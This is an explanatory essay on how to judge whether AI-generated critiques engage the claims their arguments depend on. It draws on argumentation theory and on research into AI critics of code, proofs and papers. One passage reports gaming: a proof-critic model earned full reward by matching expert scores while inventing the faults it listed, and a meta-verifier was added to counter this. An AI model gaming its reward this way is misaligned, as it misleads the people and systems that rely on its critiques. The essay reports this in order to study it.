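# Measuring whether AI-generated critiques engage the claim under review

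## What it means for a critique to engage a claim

An AI-generated critique is a text in which a language model points out faults in another piece of work, such as a scientific paper, an argument, a computer program or another model's answer. These critiques are now fluent and detailed, and much of their content is true. But a page of accurate remarks on a paper may still address none of the claims on which the paper's conclusion depends.

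The *position* is the text under review, with its conclusion and the reasons given for it. A *critique* is a text about what is wrong with a position, and it may contain several criticisms. A claim is *load-bearing* if its failure would remove much of the support for the conclusion, whether the author stated the claim or only relied on it. *Engagement* is the degree to which a critique addresses load-bearing claims that the position actually makes or needs. It doesn't depend on whether the criticism succeeds, because a critic can pick the right claim to attack and be wrong about it.

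### Why people ask models for critiques

AI-generated critiques were first used to help people supervise language models. Companies train these models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters can't mark down faults they don't see. Checking a fault that someone else has pointed out is usually easier than finding it. On that assumption, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to write critiques of summaries. People who were given these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who weren't. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the approach to computer code. CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained to write the critiques, caught substantially more planted bugs than experienced contractors OpenAI paid to review code. OpenAI now automatically reviews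 every pull request (a proposed change to shared code) inside the company.

Saunders and colleagues required their model to produce a critique even when the answer was perfect. This made it possible to score separately whether the answer needed a critique and whether the critique was good. Because a critic under this instruction always reports a fault, its report is very little evidence that the answer has one.

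Conferences and journals have a more practical motive: they receive too many papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how AAAI, a large AI conference, responded when its submissions doubled in a year to more than 30,000. An AI system wrote one clearly labelled review for each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review, in less than a day and for less than a dollar a paper. The reviews gave no scores or recommendations, so any use they had came from their criticisms.

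Critiques also go to other models. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) trained a critic of mathematical proofs and used its scores to reward a second model for writing better ones. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an agent for open mathematical problems in which a critic decides whether a draft solution is good enough to accept. On almost all problems, the critic helped keep out wrong solutions. However, it accepted one solution that human referees later rejected for relying on a technical assertion that the cited references did not prove. On another problem, it rejected every version of a solution that the referees judged correct up to minor revisions.

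In each of these uses, a person or program has to act on the critique, so a fluent critique that doesn't engage the claim does damage. McAleese and colleagues warn that an invented bug can lead a person into a mistake they would otherwise have avoided. In peer review, such critiques mostly waste time and hurt morale. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, recalls an AI-generated review of more than 30 bullet points on a paper that Li was also reviewing. Life sciences journals normally require authors to answer every point, and Li considers a lengthy review that misses the core scientific issues far worse than one that simply asks for less work. Ou, Walden and colleagues (2025), in *CLAIMCHECK*, similarly say that it is now easy to produce a plausible, if generic, review but hard to tie it to the paper's claims.

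### An invented memo and six critiques

The following example is invented. A company is considering an AI assistant for its customer-service desk, and a manager writes a memo with this argument:

1. The assistant answered 480 of 500 test questions correctly.
2. The test questions resemble customers' questions.
3. So the assistant will answer about 96% of customers' questions correctly.
4. Staff liked the assistant.
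5. So the company should deploy it.

Six critiques come back, each with a single criticism:

- A: The test questions came from the manual, not from customers.
- B: Only 12 staff were asked.
- C: The memo is wrong that the assistant never errs.
- D: The evaluation should be more thorough.
- E: 480 of 500 is not 96%.
- F: The memo ignores what a wrong answer costs.

Suppose that A and B are right about the facts. Critique A then targets a premise that the memo's argument depends on. Only claim 2 connects the test to the customers. Without it, the 480 correct answers show how well the assistant handles the manual's wording, which may be quite different from how a customer would ask about a missing order. The manager might have a reply, perhaps that the manual's questions were taken from old customer calls. In that case A would fail, but it would still have targeted a claim that the memo needs.

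Critique B is true, since twelve people are a small sample, but it barely weakens the case for deployment, which would be almost as strong without claim 4.

Critique C is a straw man, a criticism of a claim that the position does not make. The manager reports 20 wrong answers in 500 and never suggests that the assistant is infallible. C is awkward to score because it is right that the assistant errs. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, handle such cases by asking human raters two separate questions: how much weaker the position would be if the attacked claims were false, and how well the critique refutes those claims. A straw man can score well on the second question but should score badly on the first.

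Critique D would fit any memo about a test. It is also hard to dispute, since more thorough evaluation is nearly always better. Cooper and colleagues tell their raters that a bare complaint that a position does not justify its claims should generally score zero. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) excludes such complaints by defining a critique as a claim plus a "witness", which is evidence, such as a counterexample or a failing test, that lets someone else check the claim. D has no witness, while A's would be the manual and the test questions laid side by side. Requiring a witness is a good way to filter out vague critiques, but B would also pass, because a headcount would serve as its witness.

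Critique E disputes a claim that the memo's conclusion depends on, but the critique is false. If 480 of 500 were, say, 60%, the memo's argument would fail. It is exactly 96%, so a reader with a calculator can dismiss E in seconds. A specialist might need days to dismiss an equally false objection to a long proof.

Critique F attacks something that the manager never wrote. The step from "about 96% correct" to "deploy it" depends on an unstated premise, roughly that wrong answers do so little harm that a 4% error rate is tolerable. That may hold for questions about opening hours, but it almost certainly does not for questions about the dose of a medicine. F engages the memo as much as A does, but a method that looks only for disputed sentences in the text will miss it. Ou and colleagues restrict their dataset to criticisms that dispute a specific claim in a paper, and set aside those that concern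 key omissions or the paper as a whole. This restriction makes labelling easier, but it would probably exclude F. A and F differ in *focus*, the part of the position that a criticism targets.

How well a critique engages a position depends on the exact wording of both. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best total consequences. The objection that the theory breaks down when utilities are infinite is a sensible reply to someone who proposes it without restriction, but nearly irrelevant if they have limited it to finite cases. Graders therefore have to read the position to judge how well a critique engages it, though some evaluation methods that take less work omit this step.

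### Engagement and the other virtues of a critique

People most easily confuse engagement with correctness. In the memo example, B is correct but hardly engages the claim, while E engages it but is incorrect. McAleese and colleagues met the same problem in code review. They imagine two critiques of a faulty program. One correctly describes a serious bug but adds a false claim, and the other contains only two minor quibbles, both accurate. Counting errors would favour the second, so they had contractors rate separately, among other things, whether a critique caught a particular known bug, whether it omitted any severe problem, and whether it contained nitpicks or invented bugs. Cooper and colleagues also score correctness separately, and note that a critique made of irrelevant nitpicks can earn full marks for it.

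A critic can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Somebody who rejects the memo because of C and E has rejected a weak memo, and has found nothing wrong with it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, observe that research on human oversight of AI has mostly tested whether judges correctly accept or reject a solution, and much less often whether the judges who reject a flawed solution have identified its actual flaw. They doubt that success of the narrower kind will carry over to harder problems, and the training of DeepSeek's proof critic gives that doubt some substance. Experts had scored each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and the critic's reward for a predicted score $s'$ against the experts' score $s$ was

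$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|,$$

so a critic that gave a worthless proof a 0 collected the full reward, whatever faults it listed. Shao and colleagues saw that it could do this while inventing the faults. Their remedy was a second model, a "meta-verifier", which checks whether the alleged faults exist and justify the score; its rating then multiplies the critic's reward. With that change the average quality of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier itself supplied those quality ratings, which is a reason for some caution about the size of the gain. Still, the quality of the reasons moved and the accuracy of the verdicts did not, so a benchmark of verdicts alone would have registered nothing. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a related check, in which a model compares the errors that a critic alleges with expert annotations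 and has instructions not to grade the proof afresh.

Severity is a judgement about how bad a fault is. If the manager had made up the staff survey, that would be grave misconduct, but the argument from claims 1 to 3 would still stand unless the discovery also gave readers reason to distrust the 480. A critic might instead show that the test left out one rare type of question, so that the true rate is nearer 95%. This would directly challenge claim 2 but change very little. Critics can also misjudge severity, whether or not their criticism engages the claim. Respondents to the AAAI survey judged the AI reviews more likely than human ones to overemphasise minor issues, as a critic would by presenting B as a fatal flaw. *ProofCouncil* mentions a model that partly identified the critical part of a proof as its weak point but asked only for minor revisions.

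Persuasiveness is easier to measure than engagement, because readers only have to say which critique they prefer. McAleese and colleagues distrust such preferences on their own because style affects them, and they planted bugs in code partly to give raters a more reliable basis for judgment. The same issue arises in the dispute over journal reviews. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found AI reviews better, by every measure they could construct, than reviews by well-paid human experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good. Li objects that a language model did some of the judging, and that the former editors who also compared the reviews had not read the papers as closely as an author or an assigned reviewer would. The point about the editors is a serious objection to using their choices to measure engagement, because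 someone who does not know what a claim rests on cannot tell which critique engages it better. If Li is right about the editors, their choices are good evidence of what experienced readers like in a review but weaker evidence of whether its criticisms engage the paper's claims.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Clanuwat (2026) objects that researchers have mostly evaluated AI reviewers by how closely they imitate human-written reviews, when a core purpose of reviewing is to find errors. If the memo's one human reviewer raised only B and D, a model that also raised B and D would score perfectly, and a model that raised A would get no credit for it. Overlap with human reviews still carries some information. If several competent reviewers independently raise A, that is a fair reason to think A matters.

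### Counting hits and measuring agreement

Most studies of critiques report their results in a handful of statistics. Suppose that specialists study the memo and list three weaknesses that matter: A, F, and the fact that the company has changed its products since the test, which none of the six critiques mentions. A model submits all six. *Precision* is the share of the model's criticisms that are on the specialists' list, here 2 of 6, or 0.33. *Recall* is the share of the specialists' list that the model found, 2 of 3, or 0.67. *F1* combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in one number that is high only when both are:

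$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

The F1 score for the six critiques is 0.44. If the model had submitted only A and F, precision would have been 1 and F1 would have been 0.8, with recall unchanged.

Padding a review therefore lowers its precision, while keeping it short risks lowering its recall. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques tend to cover more of the real problems but are also more likely to contain nitpicks and invented bugs. The trade-off is not fixed, since OpenAI reports that its code reviewer improved on both measures once it could consult the whole codebase and run programs. Both measures also treat the specialists' list as the truth, so a sound criticism that the specialists missed counts against the model.

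Whether such a list deserves that trust depends partly on whether different specialists would have drawn up the same one. Raw agreement flatters them. Imagine two raters who each call 80 of 100 criticisms "engaged". If they handed out the labels at random in those proportions, they would still agree about 68% of the time. *Cohen's kappa*, as James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, explains, corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement $P_e$ expected by chance:

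$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

If these two raters in fact agree on 80 of the 100, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

*Krippendorff's alpha* also measures agreement between raters, by comparing observed with expected disagreement, $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and on an ordered scale it can count ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. James notes that not all researchers accept the customary labels for ranges of these values, such as "moderate" or "substantial", and that agreement measures the consistency of ratings but does not establish their quality. For example, two raters agree completely if they both mistake D for a serious objection.

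## Relevance and focus: where a criticism can land

Two raters may disagree about whether critique A engages the memo because each thinks the critique targets a different point in the argument. Argumentation theorists have terms for these points. They developed the terms mainly for conversations between people, but most also apply to written reviews.

### Four features of a criticism

In *About the Ways of Criticism*, Krabbe and van Laar describe a critical reaction by its focus, norm, force and level. Focus matters most for engagement, because a rater who doesn't know which claim a critic is disputing can't tell how much depends on that claim.

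To locate the focus, they break an argument into single steps. Each step has a conclusion, one or more reasons, and a *connection premise*, a conditional linking the reasons to the conclusion. People often leave this premise unstated. In the memo's first step, it would be: if the assistant answered 480 of 500 test questions correctly, and the test questions resemble customers' questions, then it will answer about 96% of customers' questions correctly.

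A critic can dispute the conclusion, a reason or the connection between them. In *tenability criticism*, the critic asks "Why P?" about a conclusion or a reason. In *connection criticism*, the critic asks "Why if P then Q?", and can do so while granting every reason. In an example from *Profiles of Dialogue* (Krabbe, 1999), Peter thinks the fine skating weather will hold, because the almanac predicts it. If Olga asks "Where?", she doubts that the almanac predicts this. If she asks "So what?", she doubts that the prediction is a good reason to expect fine weather.

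In the memo, A is a tenability criticism of claim 2, and F is a connection criticism of the step to "deploy it". E is also a connection criticism, because it disputes the arithmetic that leads from claim 1 to claim 3, but it is false. B could be either kind. If "staff liked the assistant" means staff in general, twelve people are weak evidence for it. If it means the staff whom the manager asked, the claim is true, and B can only be a criticism of how much that claim supports. D is nominally a connection criticism, because its objection is that the evidence isn't enough, but it doesn't identify anything missing. C has no focus anywhere in the memo.

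These labels depend on how much the author wrote down. If the manager had left out claim 2, as many managers would, A would have been a connection criticism with the same wording, and it would have damaged the memo just as much. A dataset limited to criticisms of stated claims, like the one Ou and colleagues built, might therefore include A only if the manager was thorough enough to state claim 2.

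Critics can also look beyond a claim's content and question its wording ("What do you mean by 'resemble'?"), the person who made it ("The manager gets a bonus for deploying this") or the situation ("This isn't the meeting for that"). Remarks about the person usually don't affect the argument. The remark about the bonus is a partial exception if the manager ran the test alone, because readers then have only the manager's word for the 480 figure.

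The *norm* is the standard the critic appeals to. Krabbe and van Laar distinguish rules of reasonable discussion, which an arguer breaks by committing a fallacy, from norms of optimality, which separate good arguments from merely permissible ones. Institutions add their own norms, such as a journal's requirement that papers include an ethics statement. A reviewer who asks for a missing statement may be right to do so, but the request doesn't change how well the paper's findings are supported.

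*Force* is what the critic does with the words, such as asking, asserting or arguing. "Why think the test questions resemble customers' questions?" has the same focus as A but is a question rather than an assertion. Cooper and colleagues' raters would probably give the bare question a score near zero, despite its excellent focus. Whether a critic may stop at a question depends on what critics are obliged to provide, which is separate from the question's focus.

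*Level* distinguishes moves within a discussion from moves about it. A critic who disputes claim 2 is still discussing the assistant, but one who accuses the manager of a fallacy starts a second discussion about whether the manager's move was permissible. Either kind of criticism can concern a claim that the argument depends on.

### Rebutting and undercutting

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways a reason can lose its force. A *rebutting defeater* is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An *undercutting defeater* is a reason to deny that the premises would be true only if the conclusion were true. Suppose a table looks red and you conclude that it is red. If you then notice a red lamp shining on it, you have an undercutting defeater. You have no evidence that the table is some other colour, but its looking red is now only weak evidence that it is red.

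Rebutting corresponds to focusing on the conclusion, and undercutting to focusing on the connection premise. Besides A and F, the table includes two more criticisms of the memo to show where this correspondence fails.

| Criticism | Focus | Pollock's class |
|---|---|---|
| A: The test questions came from the manual | Reason (claim 2) | Neither, unless claim 2 is treated as a conclusion in its own right |
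| F: The memo ignores what a wrong answer costs | Connection premise of the last step | Undercutting, once the critic adds that wrong answers are costly |
| G: In a live trial, the assistant answered only 70% of customers' questions correctly | Conclusion of the first step (claim 3) | Rebutting |
| H: Why do the test questions resemble customers' questions? | Reason (claim 2) | Neither, because H gives no reason |

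Pollock's pair has no separate category for an attack on a premise, which is probably the most common kind of criticism reviewers make. It also has no category for a bare question, because a defeater must be a reason. A criticism's classification can also change easily. If the critic behind F adds that wrong answers would cost more than the assistant saves, F becomes a rebuttal of claim 5, although its subject is still the cost of errors.

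Unlike an undercutting criticism, G doesn't show the author which step to repair. The manager learns that claim 3 is probably false but still has to work out whether the test questions were unrepresentative or somebody marked the answers too generously. G still engages the memo, because the case for deployment depends on claim 3.

Rebuttals of the final conclusion are harder to match to a part of the argument. Suppose a critic writes that the company shouldn't deploy the assistant because a regulator is about to ban such systems. The critic disputes none of the manager's stated reasons but still engages the memo, because the step from those reasons to "deploy it" needs the unstated assumption that nothing outweighs the benefits. Raters who were asked only which stated reasons the critic had attacked would record "none".

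### What makes a criticism relevant

All six original critiques are about the assistant, the test or the staff, so sharing a subject with the memo is almost no evidence of engagement. Walton and Macagno (2016), in *Profiles of Dialogue for Relevance*, call this overlap *topical relevance* and distinguish it from *probative relevance*. A proposition is probatively relevant to a disputed claim if it starts or forms part of a chain of argument for or against the claim, and that chain makes some difference to how acceptable the claim is. In one of their examples, a friend says Brand X coffee tastes better than Brand Y, and somebody replies that the friend is mistaken because the maker of Brand X also made a product that killed thousands of children. The deaths may be an excellent reason not to buy the coffee, but they have no bearing on its taste.

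The problem with defining relevance by chains is that an ingenious person can build a chain from almost anything. During a debate on family allowances in the Canadian House of Commons, a member attacked the government for letting shops sell substandard tuna. The Speaker asked what tuna had to do with the bill. The member first answered that both concerned the health and welfare of Canadians, which is only topical relevance, and then described the families who would lose money as "often surviving on tuna". Walton and Macagno accept that this description links tuna to the bill, though the member gave no evidence for it.

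*The Irrelevance Of Relevance* (Botting, 2013) examines the logician John Woods's fear that theories of relevance would make everything relevant to everything, or nothing relevant to anything. Botting notes that anyone can make any argument valid by adding the premise "if these reasons are true, so is the conclusion", so a chain from reasons to conclusion is always available on paper.

Walton and Macagno reply, in effect, that the links have to be acceptable, so a point isn't relevant if the missing link between it and the claim is false. They discuss a senator who defended Windsor, Ontario, after a novelist called it grimy, by citing its flower park, its fine schools and its hard-working, tolerant people. The park is somewhat relevant, because a city with one of the best flower parks in Canada is less likely to be grimy. The schools would be relevant only if fine schools were a sign of a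 clean city, and they aren't.

This reply makes relevance harder to judge, because a rater needs to know enough about the subject to tell whether the link holds. Engagement still doesn't depend on the criticism succeeding, provided that raters judge whether the critic's assertion is true separately from whether the link holds. E, for instance, is false but relevant. A critic who says the assistant has an ugly logo may be right, but the criticism is irrelevant because no acceptable premise connects the logo to the error rate.

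Krabbe's "So what?" is a demand for a link, and an author can also use it on a critic. If the manager says "So what?" to criticism B, the critic can answer that claim 4 is now shaky, but has very little to add if the manager asks again. Criticism A, by contrast, leads to the conclusion in two steps. If the test questions weren't typical, the 96% is unreliable, and the case for deployment relies on the 96%.

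Anybody can also ask "So what?" about any step, including the answer to the last "So what?", so a stubborn critic need never stop. Krabbe's examples contain a partial answer to this problem. If Peter and Olga both know that the weather is good, and Olga suddenly asks why she should believe it, Peter may fairly ask what has made her doubt it. Likewise, a reviewer who challenges a link that the whole field accepts may fairly be asked for a reason to doubt it.

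*Connection premises* argues for another limit. People who give reasons for a conclusion commit themselves to the link between those reasons and that conclusion, but it argues that they can sometimes defend the link without accepting any general rule. The manager should be able to explain why 96% is good enough for this service desk. A critic who asks "Would you deploy anything that was right 96% of the time?" is demanding a defence of a general rule that the memo doesn't need.

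J. Anthony Blair, who helped to found informal logic, treated a premise as relevant when it lends support to a conclusion, and doubted that anyone could analyse this support into simpler concepts. In a passage that Botting quotes, Blair compares recognising it to seeing a pattern. People perceive that the premises support the conclusion, and can then write down the *warrant*, the principle that they take to justify the step. Two raters who see different patterns seem unable to settle their dispute by perception alone, but writing down the warrants at least shows them what they disagree about. For example, one rater may believe that assistants popular with staff generally work out well, while the other has seen popular software fail.

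Botting thinks a formal theory couldn't do better. To apply its conditions to a case, a rater would have to judge that meeting them bears on whether the premise is relevant, which is another judgement of relevance. If this is right, a rubric of any length can guide raters' judgement but can't replace it.

In *Relevance in Arguments*, Reitan (2024) objects to the search for a single notion of relevance. A deduction, a statistical generalisation and an analogy rely on different kinds of warrant, so relevance differs among them too. The warrant also has to suit the case, since a statistical method can be sound in general but useless for the data at hand. The definition of a load-bearing claim avoids some of this difficulty because it depends only on how much support would disappear if the claim failed. Raters still have to judge this differently for a proof and a survey, which is one reason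 theorists have drawn up separate critical questions for different types of argument.

### Which claims carry the load

Relevance is an easy standard to meet, and B barely meets it. B differs from A because of how the memo's argument is structured. *Linked* premises support a conclusion only together, while *convergent* premises each support it independently.

Claims 1 and 2 are linked, since neither shows much about customers without the other. Claims 3 and 4, the accuracy estimate and the staff's opinion, are convergent because each supports deployment separately. The assistant's answers would be just as accurate if the staff hated its tone.

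A crude model shows what this does to a criticism. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that two linked premises are true, and treat them as independent. The support that they give is

$$S_{\text{linked}} = p_1 p_2.$$

If both are 0.9, support is 0.81. If a critic shows that either premise is false, it drops to zero. For two convergent reasons, let $a$ and $b$ be the chances that each would be enough to justify the conclusion by itself, again independently:

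$$S_{\text{convergent}} = 1 - (1 - a)(1 - b).$$

If the accuracy estimate has a strength of 0.8 and the staff's opinion 0.3, and the two are independent, support for the claim is 0.86. Refuting the staff's opinion lowers support by 0.06, to 0.80, while refuting the accuracy estimate lowers it by 0.56, to 0.30. These numbers are invented, and real reasons are seldom independent, but the two drops show roughly how B and A differ.

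The model also shows why adding up the scores of a critique's separate criticisms doesn't give a valid score for the whole. Suppose a position has two convergent reasons, each worth 0.8, so that support is 0.96. Removing either one lowers support by only 0.16, so a rater who considers them one at a time might call neither load-bearing, even though removing both lowers support by the full 0.96. With linked premises, adding the scores overstates the damage, because refuting the second premise does no further damage once the first has been refuted.

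Reasons that look convergent may also share an unstated premise. If the manager added that a second team had tested the assistant and got 95%, A might seem much less serious. But if the second team also took its questions from the manual, A would weaken both results. Authors rarely mention such a dependence, and it may be the most important weakness a critic can find in the work.

A rater can use David Hitchcock's test, which Reitan describes, to tell whether a premise in a linked set is relevant. The rater removes the premise, and if the remaining premises still support the conclusion, it wasn't relevant. Reitan objects that anyone applying the test must already be able to recognise support. That is a fair objection to the test as a definition, but it matters less when the test is an instruction for raters, who can usually recognise support in a field they know. They do have to limit the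 test to linked premises, because if they applied it to two good convergent reasons, they would judge each irrelevant in turn.

An argument may depend on a claim and still have its main fault elsewhere. In the *Topics*, Aristotle considers the argument that Socrates is writing because he is sitting and whoever sits is writing. An objector could show that Socrates is standing, and the argument would fail. Aristotle doesn't count this as a solution, because the mistake is in "whoever sits is writing" and will return as soon as Socrates sits down. Similarly, a critic might show that the manager's 480 was a misprint for 380. This error is serious and worth reporting, but correcting it would leave the manual's questions in the test.

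Unstated premises are harder to assess because a critic has to write them before attacking them. The least that F can attribute to the manager is the bare connection premise that if the assistant is right about 96% of the time, the company should deploy it. "A 4% error rate does tolerably little harm" is more informative, and the argument does need something like it. "Wrong answers never do any harm" assumes more than the argument needs. A rough check is to ask whether the manager could give up the proposed premise and keep the argument. If so, the argument doesn't depend on that premise, and a critic who attacks it is attacking a claim the critic made up.

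Sometimes a reader shouldn't supply a missing premise. Botting imagines a student who pleads for an A because she would be unhappy without one. To complete her argument, a reader would have to assume she believes that her unhappiness affects what mark she deserves, and presumably she knows it doesn't. Botting suggests that she is asking for something other than the truth to decide the matter, and may not be arguing at all.

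### Straw men and ambiguous positions

Krabbe cites a rule from pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument as a means of resolving disagreements. The rule requires an attack on a standpoint to relate to the standpoint that the other party has really advanced. A straw man breaks this rule. It can focus on something definite that is outside the other party's position, so checks for clarity, evidence and truth won't catch it.

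People can make a straw man out of a doubt as well as a claim. Suppose Peter says the skating weather will hold, Olga asks "Why?", and he answers "Why not?". If he means that she must now prove the weather will change, he is attacking a view she never expressed. Authors do the same to reviewers when they treat "I don't see why these questions are typical" as a claim that the questions are atypical, and then demand proof.

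In a less obvious version, a critic quotes the author accurately but refutes only the weakest of the author's reasons, then announces that the case has collapsed. B would do this if it began "The case for deployment rests on the opinions of twelve people". The manager did report that staff liked the assistant, so a rater who only checked the quotation would miss that B had misrepresented the claim's role in the argument.

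Criticisms are hard to judge when the position they target is unclear. Walton and Macagno point out that the friends in the coffee example may be discussing which brand to buy. The remark about the children's deaths would then be a reasonable objection, though it is irrelevant if the issue is taste. Before calling a criticism a straw man, a rater has to decide which issue the author was addressing.

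Readers are usually advised to be charitable and choose the reading that gives the author the best argument, but charity without limits would protect everyone from criticism. As Botting points out, anyone can make any argument valid by adding a premise, so a reader who always did this would never find a faulty inference. Botting thinks that in practice readers interpret and evaluate together, and sometimes refuse to supply a premise because they can see that the arguer has only a bad reason for it.

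Charity can also favour two readings at once. In another of Krabbe's examples, Peter argues that the skating weather will hold because the weather will be good for sports. If he means all sports, his reason is obviously false. If he means some sports, it is true but doesn't show that the weather will be good for skating. The word "resemble" in the memo is ambiguous in a similar way. It may mean that the test questions cover the same topics as customers' questions, which is probably true but leaves open whether the assistant can cope with customers' wording. It may mean that they match in wording and difficulty as well, which would support the 96% but is doubtful if the test questions came from the manual. The first reading makes the premise more plausible, while the second makes the inference stronger. The second is better for judging engagement because claim 3 depends on it. If the manager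 meant only the first, the argument has a gap at the point A attacks.

A critic can set out both readings of a claim and show what goes wrong on each, instead of choosing one, as Olga does with "sports". Peter then has to offer a third reading. He says he meant winter sports, but Krabbe doubts that this solves his problem. In conversation, Olga could have asked Peter what he meant. The writer of a one-off review can't wait for an answer, so they should state which reading they are criticizing. Raters can then compare that reading with the text instead of guessing what the critic meant.

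## Critical questions and what a critic owes

A critic who has found the right claim to attack still has to decide what to ask about it and whether asking is enough. Argumentation theorists have studied both problems using *argumentation schemes*, common patterns of everyday reasoning. An argument that fits a scheme supports its conclusion only provisionally, because new information can overturn it. Each scheme has a list of *critical questions* whose answers could weaken an argument of that type.

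### The questions for expert opinion

The scheme for expert opinion has two premises and a conclusion, as Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, presents it:

- Source E is an expert in a subject that includes claim A.
- E says that A is true.
- So A is true.

Suppose the manager defended claim 2 of the memo by writing that Dr Silva, a linguist, says the test questions resemble customers' questions. Walton's six critical questions would then apply to Silva.

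| Critical question | An answer that would hurt the manager's argument |
|---|---|
| Expertise: How credible is E as an expert? | Silva has only just begun her training |
| Field: Is E an expert in the field that A belongs to? | Silva studies medieval poetry |
| Opinion: What did E say that implies A? | Silva said only that both sets of questions were in plain English |
| Trustworthiness: Is E personally reliable? | The assistant's maker pays Silva |
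| Consistency: Do other experts agree with A? | Two other linguists compared the questions and disagree |
| Backup evidence: Does E have evidence for A? | Silva has never read a customer's question |

The field, opinion and backup questions can defeat the argument. If Silva is an expert in something else, never made the claim, or made it without looking, her opinion adds almost no support. The expertise question is more often a request for detail, because credibility comes in degrees. If she has five years' experience instead of twenty, her opinion carries less weight but still counts. The trustworthiness and consistency questions can either weaken the argument or defeat it. A fee from the assistant's maker is a reason for caution, whereas a history of writing whatever clients pay for is a reason to ignore her.

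The way a critic asks a question matters too. Walton and Godden (2005), in *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes*, distinguish a weak sense, in which the critic only probes, from a strong sense, in which the question implies an objection. Their example is the scheme for practical reasoning, which leads from a goal to an action. One of its questions is whether the arguer could reach the goal by other means. If the critic asks it weakly, the arguer can reply "None that I can think of. Can you?", and the argument stands again. A critic who asks it strongly implies that a better option exists and has to name it.

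The memo's last step, from the benefits of the assistant to "deploy it", is also practical reasoning. The scheme's other questions are whether the proposed action is acceptable, whether it is possible, whether it has bad side effects and whether it conflicts with other goals. The question about side effects leads to critique F, on the cost of wrong answers, so a critic working down the list could find F without first noticing the unstated premise. None of the questions leads to A, because the inference from test questions to customers' questions belongs to a different type of argument. The questions also apply to any proposal, so "Are there side effects?" is no more specific than D until someone names the side effects. When researchers have language models write critical questions, those questions may be just as generic.

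Walton and Godden accept that good answers to every critical question on a list don't settle the matter, since other considerations may count against the conclusion. They think people can finish evaluating an argument of this kind only relative to the information they have at the time.

### Who has to supply the evidence

If a critic asks only "Is Silva reliable?", it isn't obvious whether the question suspends the manager's argument until the manager answers. Walton earlier held that an appropriate critical question puts the burden of proof back on the arguer. But then a critic could suspend any argument from expert opinion by reciting six questions. If a question instead had no effect until the critic backed it with evidence, the manager could cite an expert who had seen no data, and the argument would stand until somebody proved that the expert hadn't seen any.

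Walton recalls that Chris Reed asked him in 2001 how to draw critical questions on an argument diagram. He couldn't find a way, because some questions seemed to defeat an argument merely by being asked, while others needed supporting evidence. He and Thomas Gordon later decided this question by question in Carneades, a computer program for modelling arguments. They treat some questions as *assumptions*, which the arguer must support if a critic raises them, and others as *exceptions*, which count against the argument only if the critic supplies evidence. In the scheme for expert opinion, backup evidence is an assumption, while unreliability and disagreement with other experts are exceptions. The manager therefore has to say what Silva looked at, but may answer the question about her reliability with "Of course she's reliable" until the critic shows, for example, that she has lied before.

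This division is sensible because an arguer who cites an expert ought to know what the expert's opinion rests on, but can hardly prove that the expert has no hidden faults. Other divisions are possible. For example, a journal that makes authors declare their funding has in effect moved part of the trustworthiness question from the exceptions to the assumptions. Walton and Godden add a later stage, in which the critic has to show that the arguer's answer is unsatisfactory and so must eventually bring in something new.

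The amount of damage a supported objection does depends on the *standard of proof*. Carneades gives each argument a weight. Let $w_+$ be the weight of the strongest argument for a claim and $w_-$ the weight of the strongest argument against it. On the "preponderance of evidence" standard, the claim is acceptable if $w_+ > w_-$. The "clear and convincing evidence" standard also requires

$$w_+ > \alpha \quad\text{and}\quad w_+ - w_- > \beta,$$

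where the user chooses the thresholds $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Suppose the best argument for deploying the assistant has a weight of 0.7 and the best objection 0.4. Deployment passes the first standard, but with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.4$ it fails the second, because the difference is only 0.3. Two raters who apply different standards could therefore agree about everything in a criticism and still disagree about how much harm it does.

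### Objections that the author has already answered

Arguers have duties even before anyone questions them. The informal logician Ralph Johnson holds that premises and a conclusion, which he calls the *illative core*, are only part of an argument meant to persuade people rationally. Such an argument also needs a *dialectical tier*, in which the arguer deals with known objections and alternative positions. Govier (1997), in *Arguing Forever?*, gives a good reason to include this tier. Premises can support a conclusion well even though it is false, and someone else may have an equally respectable argument against it. She also cites Deanna Kuhn's interviews with 160 people about the causes of unemployment, failure at school and reoffending, in which half couldn't state an objection to their own view.

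Govier worries that the requirement to answer objections may never end. If every argument needs replies to objections, and each reply is itself an argument, then each reply needs replies to the objections against it, and so on. Johnson (2002), in *The Dialectical Tier Revisited*, answers that he meant the requirement only for the model case of an argument. He adds that premises raise the same problem, since they can need support too, and whatever allows an arguer to stop defending premises should also allow them to stop answering objections. He also hopes to limit the duty by specifying which objections matter. But he concedes in a note that the regress may return within the model cases, and doesn't try to solve that.

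Aikin (2018), in *Why the Dialectical Tier is an Epistemic Animal*, sees here the old problem of justification, that every reason seems to need a further reason, and thinks the old solutions carry over. Some replies may end in an experience or intuition that needs no argument. A coherent theory as a whole may answer a challenge. Or arguments may be endless, and people stop because they are tired or hungry, promising to continue if more questions come up.

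Govier's own solution is the most useful for anyone who has to judge a finished text. She distinguishes an *exhaustive case*, which answers every objection raised up to a given time, from a *good case*, which answers the significant ones. An objection can be significant because it would refute the position or make the argument worthless if it held, or because the audience takes it seriously. The first of these criteria is close to the test for a load-bearing claim. A language model can produce forty objections to the memo in a minute, but on Govier's account the manager has to answer only the significant ones.

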